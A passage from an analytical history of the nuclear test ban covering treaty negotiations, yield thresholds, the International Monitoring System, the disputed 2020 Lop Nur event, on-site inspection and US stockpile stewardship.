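President George H. W. Bush called the restrictions "highly objectionable" but signed the bill on 2 October, a month before an election. The same bill funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The United States had conducted its last test, Divider, on 23 September, the day before Congress finished work on the bill.

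Johnson uses this history to argue against the view that Washington calmly adjusted its policy to the end of the Cold War. Her evidence is good, since the president, the defense secretary and the national security adviser all opposed the halt. But the end of the Cold War helps explain why the halt became law in 1992 after similar measures had failed in 1986 and 1987.

President Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, inherited a halt to testing due to expire in July. Some of his officials wanted to resume testing or to seek a treaty that allowed explosions up to 1 kiloton. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, insisted on hearing from the laboratories and their critics first, and concluded that the stockpile did not need more tests. Clinton extended the halt on 3 July. Britain, which tested in Nevada and had planned at least three more tests, had to stop too.

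### The yields that governments wanted to keep

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that then had 38 member states, began work on the treaty in January 1994. The hardest question was what counts as a test. The five nuclear states discussed this privately under the heading "activities not prohibited". Most wanted to leave "nuclear explosion" undefined so they could continue very small explosions, but they disagreed about how small these had to be. Johnson reports the following positions, some pieced together from accounts of closed meetings.

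| State | Yield it wanted to keep, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | No figure of its own; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold |

The American figure came from the safety criterion for warheads and would have permitted hydronuclear experiments like those of 1960. China's main demand was to ban every weapon test that released any nuclear energy but exempt explosions for civil engineering.

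Britain and France also asked for occasional safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", which France suggested might mean once every 5 or 10 years. The other three nuclear states opposed this because nobody could verify that such a test did not also help develop a new weapon design. Britain and France withdrew the idea in April 1995. The United States had already dropped its proposal to let any party leave the treaty easily after ten years.

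Several states without nuclear weapons wanted a wider ban. Indonesia proposed to forbid testing by computer simulation, and Iran proposed to close the test sites. Germany and Sweden wanted to outlaw preparations for a test, which would have addressed the weakness of the 1958 halt, when each side prepared to test while observing it. Opponents replied that preparations are hard to define and expensive to monitor, and the disguised American preparations of 1961 supported their objection. None of these proposals reached the final text.

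### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the last French and Chinese series

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its parties had to decide in 1995 how long to extend it. Many of them had complained for years that the nuclear states had not delivered the test ban mentioned in the treaty's preamble. The 1990 review conference ended without a final document because the United States would not accept Mexico's terms for a commitment to negotiate a ban.

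The non-aligned states therefore wanted to finish the test ban before the conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1995. France wanted the extension first, and its ambassador warned that failure to extend the treaty could put French support for a test ban in doubt. In mid-1994 Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the test ban talks, planned to issue a complete draft. He dropped the plan after France threatened to leave and Britain and China also objected.

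In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. An accompanying decision called for a complete test ban no later than 1996. By agreeing to the extension, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their strongest leverage before they had the test ban they wanted. But they had obtained a deadline, and the nuclear states could not ignore it without discrediting the extension they had just secured.

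China tested on 15 May, days after the conference. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended Mitterrand's halt and announced up to eight final tests in the Pacific. France held six between September 1995 and January 1996, despite worldwide protests, and China held its last on 29 July 1996. France had told the Geneva talks in 1994 that it would need simulation to maintain its weapons, but it had not yet perfected the methods. As in 1958, the approaching deadline encouraged states to test while they could, though on a much smaller scale.

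### The JASON study and zero yield

The American government was divided over how much testing to keep. According to the Congressional Record, a Senate defence bill still authorised a programme of hydronuclear experiments in August 1995, and Exon tried to remove that programme from the bill. The government had asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence, whether very small tests would add much to confidence in its warheads. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired the study group, which included four veterans of the weapons laboratories.

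The argument in JASON's *Nuclear Testing* (1995) depends largely on boosting. Designers put a small amount of deuterium and tritium, both isotopes of hydrogen, inside the primary as a gas. The first fission heats the gas until it fuses, and the neutrons from fusion cause much more fission. Most of the primary's yield depends on this step, so a test too small to start it reveals little about whether the weapon will work.

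| Size of experiment or test | Value to the United States, according to JASON |
|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | Useful data on how weapon materials behave |
| Up to 4 pounds | Limited; could confirm safety in an accident, which the stockpile did not need |
| Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading view of fission before boosting |
| About 500 tons | Evidence that boosting has begun, from which designers could estimate the full yield |
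| Above about 10 kilotons | Certification of a repair to a very serious fault |

Tests of 500 tons would help most in checking primaries that the laboratories rebuilt years later, perhaps with changed materials or processes. The United States would therefore have to continue them indefinitely, which would turn a complete ban into another threshold treaty. JASON ranked such tests below careful inspection of the stockpile and simple changes that would give warheads a larger margin of performance, such as replacing the boost gas more often.

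If JASON was right, the small yields that the United States, Britain and Russia wanted were of little use to an experienced designer, and even the yields France wanted were below 500 tons. However, the study assumed that the United States would build no new designs, and it relied on a record of more than 1,000 tests. States with shorter records might have learned more from small explosions. The conclusions therefore made the complete ban look less restrictive for the United States than for its rivals.

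JASON delivered its summary on 3 August. France announced a week later that it would accept a ban on explosions of any size, and Clinton did the same on 11 August. Britain and Russia later followed. A zero limit ended the bargaining over thresholds, since any higher figure would have suited some nuclear states better than others. JASON noted that checking a very low limit would require cooperative monitoring at the test sites, and a zero limit was no easier to check.

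Clinton attached six safeguards to his decision. The United States would maintain its warheads through a stockpile stewardship programme, preserve modern laboratories, stay able to resume testing, improve its monitoring and strengthen its intelligence on other countries' programmes. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a warhead type critical to the deterrent. The main change from the Joint Chiefs' safeguards of 1963 was to the first, which had originally promised a large programme of underground tests.

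### What the treaty defines and what it leaves open

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The parties must also prevent such explosions in territory under their control and may not help others carry them out. Australia had proposed the core wording in March 1995, drawing on the 1963 treaty. Unlike that treaty, the CTBT covers every environment.

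The treaty sets out the monitoring system and inspection procedure in detail, but it does not define a nuclear explosion or state a yield limit of zero. The American government thought a technical definition was unnecessary and likely to cause trouble. The zero-yield standard is based on what governments said during the talks. The American government interprets this standard as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction and permitting subcritical experiments, which do not produce one.

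Defining what the ban covered would have been hard. Some nuclei split even in a subcritical experiment, and powerful lasers can cause tiny bursts of fusion, so a ban on every release of nuclear energy would have gone too far. But without a definition, a state could interpret the ban more loosely than others did, just as the American government had secretly decided in 1959 that hydronuclear experiments were not tests. Later accusations about very small explosions stem from this lack of a definition.

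The treaty also allows weapons work that doesn't involve nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* points out that nuclear states may still maintain, rebuild and even improve existing weapons. In June 1996, China gave up its demand that the treaty allow civil nuclear explosions. In return, a review conference ten years after the treaty enters into force may consider allowing them, but only by consensus.

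### The rule of 44 states

Article XIV allows the treaty to enter into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. The 44 were members of the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996, took part in that year's work and had nuclear power or research reactors. They included the five recognised nuclear states, as well as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Such a rule was unusual. The treaty of 1963 had needed only its three original parties to ratify it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, needed any 65 ratifications. Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky even if each is very likely to agree. For example, if each of 44 states independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 41%. The rule was even riskier in practice because the states' decisions were linked. Pakistan would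 not join without India.

India had called for a halt to testing in 1954, but in June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that it would not sign the treaty. India objected that the nuclear states had accepted no timetable for giving up their weapons and could go on improving them by other means. It also argued that a treaty could not impose obligations on a state that had refused to join. This argument was weak on a strict legal reading, since Article XIV imposed no duty on India to ratify, but it was stronger politically because every state waiting for the treaty to take effect would have a reason to press India. India also wanted to keep its option to test, which it used in May 1998.

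Negotiators kept India on the list mainly because Russia, China and Britain insisted. These governments did not want to give up testing permanently while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Naming only those three would have looked discriminatory, so the negotiators chose a criterion based on reactors that also covered many other states. The United States would have accepted an easier rule, but the conference worked by consensus, and removing India could have lost the support of states whose participation mattered even more.

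The deadline, a few months away, also favoured keeping the rule, since reopening Article XIV could have unsettled compromises on inspections and civil explosions. The text provided for a conference on speeding up ratification if the treaty was not in force after three years, but the conference could not waive the requirement. Some governments may also have been content with a treaty that took a long time to bind them. The Acronym Institute, which Johnson co-founded, fairly calls the entry rule the treaty's "Achilles heel", but an easier rule might have left the negotiators without Russia or China, and a test ban without either would have been worth much less.

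In August India used the consensus rule to stop the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the text. Australia then submitted it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. The Assembly left Article XIV unchanged, so India could still block the treaty's entry into force. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and 71 states signed that day, including all five recognised nuclear states.

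## What the monitoring network can and cannot detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide monitoring system, and governments have built more than 90% of it although the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs. A Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which the signatories set up in November 1996, runs the system. The commission is usually called the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), after the body it is preparing for, which will formally exist only when the treaty enters into force.

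### What the stations record

The International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when it is complete. The table shows its state at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A facility is certified if it meets the technical requirements and is in operation.

| Facility | What it does | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Detect waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
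| Auxiliary seismic stations | Help to fix an event's position, depth and size | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Detect sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Detect very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Collect radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
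| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect the energy of an explosion and locate its source, but they cannot show that the explosion was nuclear, because a large enough charge of ordinary explosive shakes the ground in much the same way. The direct evidence of a nuclear explosion is radioactive material. Rock traps most of the particles from a well-contained underground test, but xenon is a gas that barely reacts with anything, so some of it may seep out through cracks. Only 26 of the 40 planned gas-detection systems were certified at the end of 2025.

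The stations are also getting old. The CTBTO has kept much of the equipment running longer than planned, but it warns that it cannot keep doing so. In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support.

### From a signal to a judgement

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre finds seismic events. A computer continuously compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a set threshold, the computer records a signal's arrival. A low threshold picks up more weak signals but also more noise.

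Other programs then look for a single place and time that could explain arrivals at several stations. Analysts check and correct the resulting list and add events that the programs missed. About 60% of the events in the centre's final bulletin start from the automatic list.

Member states receive the data in near real time, according to Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary (interviewed by Chaitanya in *Global N-monitoring system transparent*). A government without satellites or its own seismic network can therefore check another government's accusation against the same recordings. The CTBTO does not rule on whether an event was a nuclear test. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states and has no procedure for calculating a yield.

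### How small an explosion the network can find

The IMS was designed to detect an explosion of 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. Floyd told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that it can now detect about 500 tons. That is about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The detection limit is much lower in many regions. The National Academy of Sciences judged in 2002 that a complete IMS could detect and identify explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It put the limit at 10 tons or less around Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 tons for the whole world, well below the CTBTO's figure. The CTBTO has reason to be cautious,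 because a worldwide figure has to hold where the network's coverage is worst, and detecting a signal takes less data than identifying its source.

Detection limits are lowest at old test sites, where seismologists can compare new signals with recordings of earlier explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report from a research centre at Livermore estimating that this method could detect an underground explosion of a few tons or less.

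All these limits are for explosions packed tightly in rock, and decoupling in a large cavity would raise them. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's 2012 report, the largest reduction on record made an explosion in salt look 70 times smaller. The council expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in other rock. It added that a government planning a secret test could not be sure in advance how much its cavity would muffle the explosion, and would risk discovery if it guessed wrong. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 2002 that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working IMS.

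Tests below about 500 tons, or somewhat higher if muffled, could therefore still go undetected under a complete ban. How much this matters depends on what a state could learn from such small explosions. The council thought that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield fission weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve implosion designs. JASON had found little use for them in 1995, but it was considering a country that had already held more than 1,000 tests, while China has held 45.

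### North Korea's tests and two earthquakes

The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The smallest was the first, in 2006, when the network was far from complete. The largest was on 3 September 2017. In its first analysis, NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, estimated that test's seismic magnitude at 5.8 and its yield at 120 kilotons.

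Nobody seriously doubted that North Korea's tests were nuclear, because the country announced them and the seismic signals were clearly those of explosions. The radioactive evidence was much patchier. IMS stations found xenon after the 2006 test but none after the 2009 test, and a station in Japan detected xenon from the 2013 test only after 55 days. Even for tests of this size, direct proof of a nuclear explosion depended on whether radioactive gas leaked out and where the wind carried it.

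Seismologists can also rule out a test when the signals are strong enough. In October 2024, two tremors in northern Iran started rumours of a nuclear explosion. Twenty-five IMS seismic stations recorded the tremors, and analysts found them similar to earthquakes in the same region in 2015 and 2018. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur, China's test site, caused similar concern in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the event's waves with those of past earthquakes and Chinese tests and found the event more like the earthquakes.

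### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

DiNanno gave no seismic data, but his colleague Christopher Yeaw did on 17 February. Yeaw described a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time, which a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

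The CTBTO's account changed over the same eleven days. Floyd first said the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) reported that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. It said they were far below 500 tons and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from its data alone. The two statements are compatible, since a signal too weak to classify cannot be identified as consistent with a nuclear test. But the first gave the impression that the network had recorded nothing, and Osugi notes that the reason for the change remains unclear.

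**Size.** NORSAR estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tons, assuming an explosion packed in rock. The US State Department's figure is 10 tons, according to SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from a German foreign policy institute. A rough check is possible with the formula for Semipalatinsk, which is in the same part of Asia:

2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

This gives a yield *Y* of about 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tons. Seismologists derived the formula from far larger explosions at a different site, so the agreement with NORSAR suggests only that the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

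If China muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40 by setting it off in a cavity, a signal of 10 tons would mean a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that a yield this large points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is partly circular, because the large yield follows only if there was a cavity, and the seismic data do not show one. Without a cavity, the yield would be 10 tons, which is a common size for a chemical explosion.

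Yeaw located the event at Lop Nur, and SWP puts it beneath the test site. Rusten (2026) points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the CTBTO's coordinates for both events are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. NORSAR could not locate the event precisely because it had a usable signal from only one station. China could therefore have tested at the site, but the public data do not place the event there.

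SWP takes the second signal as a further sign of a muffled test, since a cavity may collapse after an explosion. But the CTBTO places the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart. Unless those positions are badly wrong, the second event cannot have been the collapse of a cavity at the site of the first. Errors that large would make a collapse possible, but they would also leave many other explanations open.

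**Type of source.** Explosions mainly produce compressional waves, while earthquakes also produce strong shear waves. NORSAR found strong compressional waves in this event, which would fit an explosion, but warned that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially from a single station. It concluded that it could not confirm or refute the accusation. The 2022 earthquake was much larger. An event of magnitude 4.8 moves the ground about 110 times as much as one of 2.75, so many more stations record it clearly.

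Kitov searched the IMS data again with a more sensitive method, which uses the recorded waves of a known event as a template to find similar waves hidden in the noise. He says this can lower the detection limit by a factor of ten. He used 76 templates to search a region about 750 kilometres across for 21 to 23 June 2020. The official bulletin lists only one event there in that time, with a magnitude of 3.87, more than an hour after the disputed one. Kitov's method found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Two-thirds fell in the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry.

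This reanalysis does little to settle the accusation. Kitov wrote it without knowing the time of the alleged test, no analyst had checked the 30 events, and the method works best near the site of a template event. The reanalysis does show how common such small events are in the region. According to Kitov, the official bulletin is complete there only above about magnitude 4.0, so an event's absence from it is weak evidence that nothing happened.

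Other public evidence is also inconclusive. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that he had found no sign of an explosive test in the available seismic data. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that day. Satellite images do show new tunnels and other construction at the site between 2020 and 2024, but the American and Russian test sites have had similar construction. No government has announced detecting radioactive material from the event.

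The public data show that a small seismic event occurred in the wider region at 09:18, but not exactly where it occurred or whether it was an explosion, let alone a nuclear one. They do rule out an unmuffled test of several hundred tons. The US government may have better evidence that it has kept secret to protect its sources, so the accusation could still be true. China could make the accusation less plausible by explaining what took place at Lop Nur, but SWP reports that it has not responded to calls for more openness.

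### Inspection on the ground

Better seismic stations would narrow this gap but could not close it. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that technology to improve the IMS already exists, at a cost. But the zero-yield standard forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases. In an experiment near that line, the chemical explosive that compresses the plutonium may release far more energy than the fission does, so a permitted experiment and a forbidden one would look alike from a distance.

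The treaty also lets states resolve doubts by sharing information about their activities in advance, asking one another for an explanation, or requesting an on-site inspection. Osugi suggests that advance notice from China might have prevented the suspicion over the 2020 event. But the treaty calls for such notice only for chemical explosions of 300 tons or more, so a 10-ton blast would not have qualified.

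A member state must request an inspection, and the CTBTO's Executive Council must approve it. The council will exist only once the treaty is in force, and until then no state has agreed to admit the inspectors. The treaty allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which is twice what the United States proposed in 1963 but equals a square only about 32 kilometres on a side. An area that size could not have covered both of the CTBTO's positions for the 2020 event, let alone the test site too. Inspectors would have needed a better location before they set out. They would also have had to move quickly, because the most useful radioactive gases decay by half within days or weeks.

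The CTBTO still rehearses inspections. In 2024 it sent nearly 100 tonnes of equipment and 40 stand-in inspectors to Hungary to search 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024). A much larger exercise followed in the Namibian desert, scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation. It was the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

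About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in the exercise. Organisers wrote a scenario and placed physical evidence in the desert, but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors and another the government under inspection, while others represented the states that had asked for the search. The inspectors practised their search techniques and the handling of evidence, which they must be able to trace from the ground to the final report. Summers and Bramnik's plan in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* called for an inspection area close to the treaty's maximum, with support from a centre in Vienna.

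An exercise like this can reveal broken equipment and unworkable procedures, but it cannot show how a nuclear state would treat inspectors at a secret site. Namibia had invited the inspectors, and everyone playing the inspected government wanted the exercise to succeed.

### Openness before the treaty is in force

States could agree on some checks without waiting for the treaty. Rusten proposes that the five recognised nuclear states develop standard instruments to measure neutrons during each other's subcritical experiments. A self-sustaining chain reaction multiplies neutrons in a way that a subcritical one does not, so the readings could show directly whether an experiment had stayed subcritical. The head of the US warhead agency publicly supported a similar approach in June 2023, and American laboratories have studied how to use it in Nevada. The Biden administration also invited observers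 from the other four states to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

Neutron measurements require inspectors to have equipment in place before the experiment. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues study a check that inspectors could carry out up to a year later. Small experiments usually take place inside a steel vessel, which traps the radioactive debris. Fission products in the debris emit gamma rays of known energies, some of which pass through the steel. Inspectors can estimate how much fission took place by using a detector outside the vessel to compare the strength of these rays with that of rays from the leftover plutonium.

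Inspectors would not know the thickness of the shielding, the amount of plutonium or the exact date of the experiment, all of which affect the measurement. The researchers therefore simulated 66 million combinations of these conditions and trained a machine-learning model on the results. For a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model correctly judged whether a yield was above or below the limit more than 95% of the time, even for yields within 100 grams of it. Its estimates of the yield were off by 12.4% on average. The simulations assume, among other things, that debris coats the inside of the vessel evenly, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real vessel.

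There is also a mismatch between what the method measures and what the standard forbids. The number of neutrons *N* in the plutonium changes as

d*N*/d*t* = *αN*

and the zero-yield standard forbids any experiment in which *α* rises above zero. The yield depends on *α*, but also on how many fissions start the reaction. In principle, a subcritical experiment that starts with many fissions could release as much energy as a briefly supercritical one that starts with few. The debris records only the total. The researchers suggest that states might one day agree on a small yield limit instead, because inspectors could check it. This would reopen the bargaining that the zero limit ended in 1995, and a limit of 1 kilogram would be close to the 1.8 kilograms that the United States originally wanted to keep.

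Both methods work only for experiments the host shows to its visitors. They could clear up suspicions about a known laboratory, and many of the present suspicions are probably of this kind, but they would not reveal an explosion in an undeclared tunnel.

Governments still depend on detection from outside to find undeclared explosions. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study the signals from decoupled explosions. The US warhead agency, the NNSA (2026), recorded the blast with seismic, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors and released tracers to study how gas escapes. The data should help reduce uncertainty about how much a cavity weakens a signal. They will not by themselves reassure other governments, since Russia and others questioned what the United States was doing in similar Nevada experiments in 2023 and 2024.

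## Weapons work without explosive tests since 1992

A test ban would do little to slow weapons development if laboratories could develop weapons without nuclear explosions, even if monitoring detected every explosion. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. Since then, it has refurbished most of its warhead types, modified several and started work on one that the Navy calls new. As far as outsiders can tell, all of these weapons stay close to designs that American laboratories tested before 1992.

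### What took the place of tests

In the 1980s Livermore argued that without testing, nobody could be sure an ageing warhead was reliable. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at the laboratory who disagreed publicly, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. He told Congress that the judgement of experienced designers, together with remanufacture, would be enough to keep warheads reliable. The stockpile stewardship programme, which Clinton made a condition of his support for a complete ban, does much more than Kidder proposed.

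The programme begins with surveillance. Every year technicians take apart a sample of each warhead type and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes. They also fly some weapons on missiles and aircraft with harmless material in place of the nuclear parts. The NNSA, the US warhead agency, lists other ageing parts besides the plutonium core of the primary, called the pit. These include high explosives, other organic materials, and uranium parts that may corrode.

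Subcritical experiments show how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. The United States carried out 34 of them in Nevada between 1997 and 2024. It is building two new facilities there for more advanced experiments. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that opposes the weapons laboratories, reports that the government plans to use the Nevada site to validate the design of the W80-4 cruise missile warhead.

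Computer simulation brings these results together. Scientists check their codes against the records of more than 1,000 American tests. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes how they had to reinterpret data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and convert codes written for much older computers. The programme's first large machine reached about a trillion calculations a second in 1996. El Capitan, its main computer in 2026, can reach 1.8 quintillion, nearly two million times as many. More computing power allows more detailed simulations, but a code can match an old test for the wrong reasons, especially if programmers adjusted it to fit that test. New experiments are therefore a better check than old data alone.

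Some of these experiments take place at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore. Its 192 laser beams heat and compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen isotopes until they fuse. On 5 December 2022 the fusion released about 3.15 megajoules, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers had delivered to the target, a result called ignition. In April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, according to NNSA head Williams (2026) in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*.

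The 2025 result equals the energy of about 2.1 kilograms of TNT. Early in the treaty talks, the United States wanted to allow nuclear explosions of up to 1.8 kilograms. It does not count laser fusion as a nuclear explosion, so its scientists may now release more fusion energy in a laboratory than that proposal would have allowed in a test. The comparison is a poor measure of military value, because a fuel capsule differs greatly from a warhead. Laser fusion helps weapons research mainly by producing temperatures and pressures that scientists can otherwise study only in a nuclear explosion.

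### What it costs

The government asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons work in the 2027 financial year. Williams's testimony divides most of it as follows.

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding production, including $4.9 billion for pits | 8.8 |
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | 6.5 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 4.8 |
| Research, technology and engineering | 4.6 |
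| Transport, security, computing and other costs | About 2.7 |

The research budget includes $1.5 billion for experiments that support stockpile assessments, $914 million for laser fusion and $910 million for simulation, a total of $3.3 billion. The Nevada test site cost roughly $810 million a year in the late 1980s, so replacing tests has probably cost more than holding them did, even after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is loose because the laboratories also did research and simulation then.

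Most of the money now goes to factories and warheads, with about a sixth for research. The request is 35% above the regular 2026 budget, according to the Department of Energy, or about 13% above if the 2026 figure includes extra money from a tax law. Williams told Congress that the agency would now concentrate on producing weapons as well as on scientific stewardship. A government can evidently spend heavily on its arsenal while observing a test ban.

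### How the laboratories judge a warhead

Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which is responsible for most non-nuclear parts, assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable. The commander of US strategic forces gives a separate judgement, and the energy and defence secretaries send the results to the president. The directors must also state whether any problem requires a nuclear test. No president has ordered one in response. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, Williams told the Senate in 2025 that every assessment since 1992 had found the deployed stockpile safe, secure and effective without explosive testing.

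Part of the technical case for each warhead is a simple ratio:

*C* = *M* / *U*

Here *M* is the margin, the amount by which a warhead's expected performance at some step exceeds the minimum needed, and *U* is the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a step needs 100 units, scientists expect 130, and the uncertainty is 10. *M*/*U* is then 30/10, or 3. If ageing lowers the expected performance to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 15, the ratio falls to 1.3. If the ratio drops below 1, scientists can no longer be confident that the step will work.

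Research can reduce the uncertainty, and maintenance, such as replacing the boost gas more often, can raise the margin. The gas contains tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years. According to Williams, the United States produced 223 grams of tritium in 2007 and 3,300 grams in 2025.

A weakness of the ratio is that *U* includes only the errors someone has thought to estimate. During the moratorium of 1958–1961, Los Alamos certified some weapons by calculation and found after testing resumed that they did not work. A repeat is less likely now because codes are far better and the warheads have a test record, but the risk grows as a laboratory departs from the tested designs.

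### Ageing plutonium

Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays. Each decay emits a particle that knocks other atoms out of place, and helium builds up in the metal. In the 1990s nobody knew how long a pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, would last, and supporters of testing could reasonably cite this as a risk.

Los Alamos and Livermore used old test data, laboratory experiments and simulations to study how plutonium ageing affects warheads, and JASON, the scientific advisory group, reviewed their work in 2006. JASON found no degradation that gave cause for near-term concern. It judged that most types of primary would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the others. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* gives a more cautious figure of at least 85 years, which would mean that the oldest pits need no replacement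 before 2063. In a 2008 memorandum, the energy and defence secretaries put the minimum lifetime at 85 to 100 years, but warned that ageing still added uncertainty.

Congress later asked for another review, which JASON agreed to divide into two phases because it was too broad for one summer's work. The covering letter for the first phase reported no "impending issues for the stockpile", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). The full study followed in March 2026 and found that pits were ageing slowly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, put the average pit's age at about 43 years. A pit of that age would reach 100 in the early 2080s.

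JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) warns that statistical analysis of historical data is risky when the original experiments had a different purpose, and recommends outside review of such work. The laboratories expect to update each weapon's margins and uncertainties, as a function of pit age, by fiscal year 2030.

These studies weaken the case for replacing pits because of their age, but new warheads need new pits even if the old ones last a century. The government wants to make at least 80 pits a year, at Los Alamos and at a plant in South Carolina that Nuclear Watch New Mexico expects to cost more than $30 billion. Los Alamos made only 31 for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011. JASON's 2026 study supports some production capacity as insurance against ageing problems, but that does not by itself justify a particular rate.

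### Confidence in the stockpile

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, when stewardship was still largely unproven. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that the country was better able to maintain its stockpile without tests than the National Academy of Sciences had expected ten years earlier. Marvin Adams, a panel member who later ran the government's warhead programmes, said that scientists understood the weapons better than they had during the years of testing (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2012). The council also warned that future judgements about ageing would need more data, and more kinds of data, than recent surveillance had supplied.

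Refurbishment raises a different concern, because each replacement part may differ slightly from the one originally tested. Gusterson reports that even a new epoxy could worry a design team. Another JASON study, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, found no evidence that such changes had together increased the risk, and concluded that similar refurbishment could extend the life of the warheads for decades without loss of confidence.

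All of these reviews concern weapons with a long test record. They are good evidence that the United States can maintain its arsenal without explosive tests, but much weaker evidence that it could trust a very different design without them.

### Refurbished, modified and new warheads

American warhead programmes since 1992 fall roughly into refurbishments, modifications and new designs. The boundaries are uncertain, partly because officials have reason to stress a warhead's similarity to earlier ones when they discuss testing and its differences when they discuss military needs.

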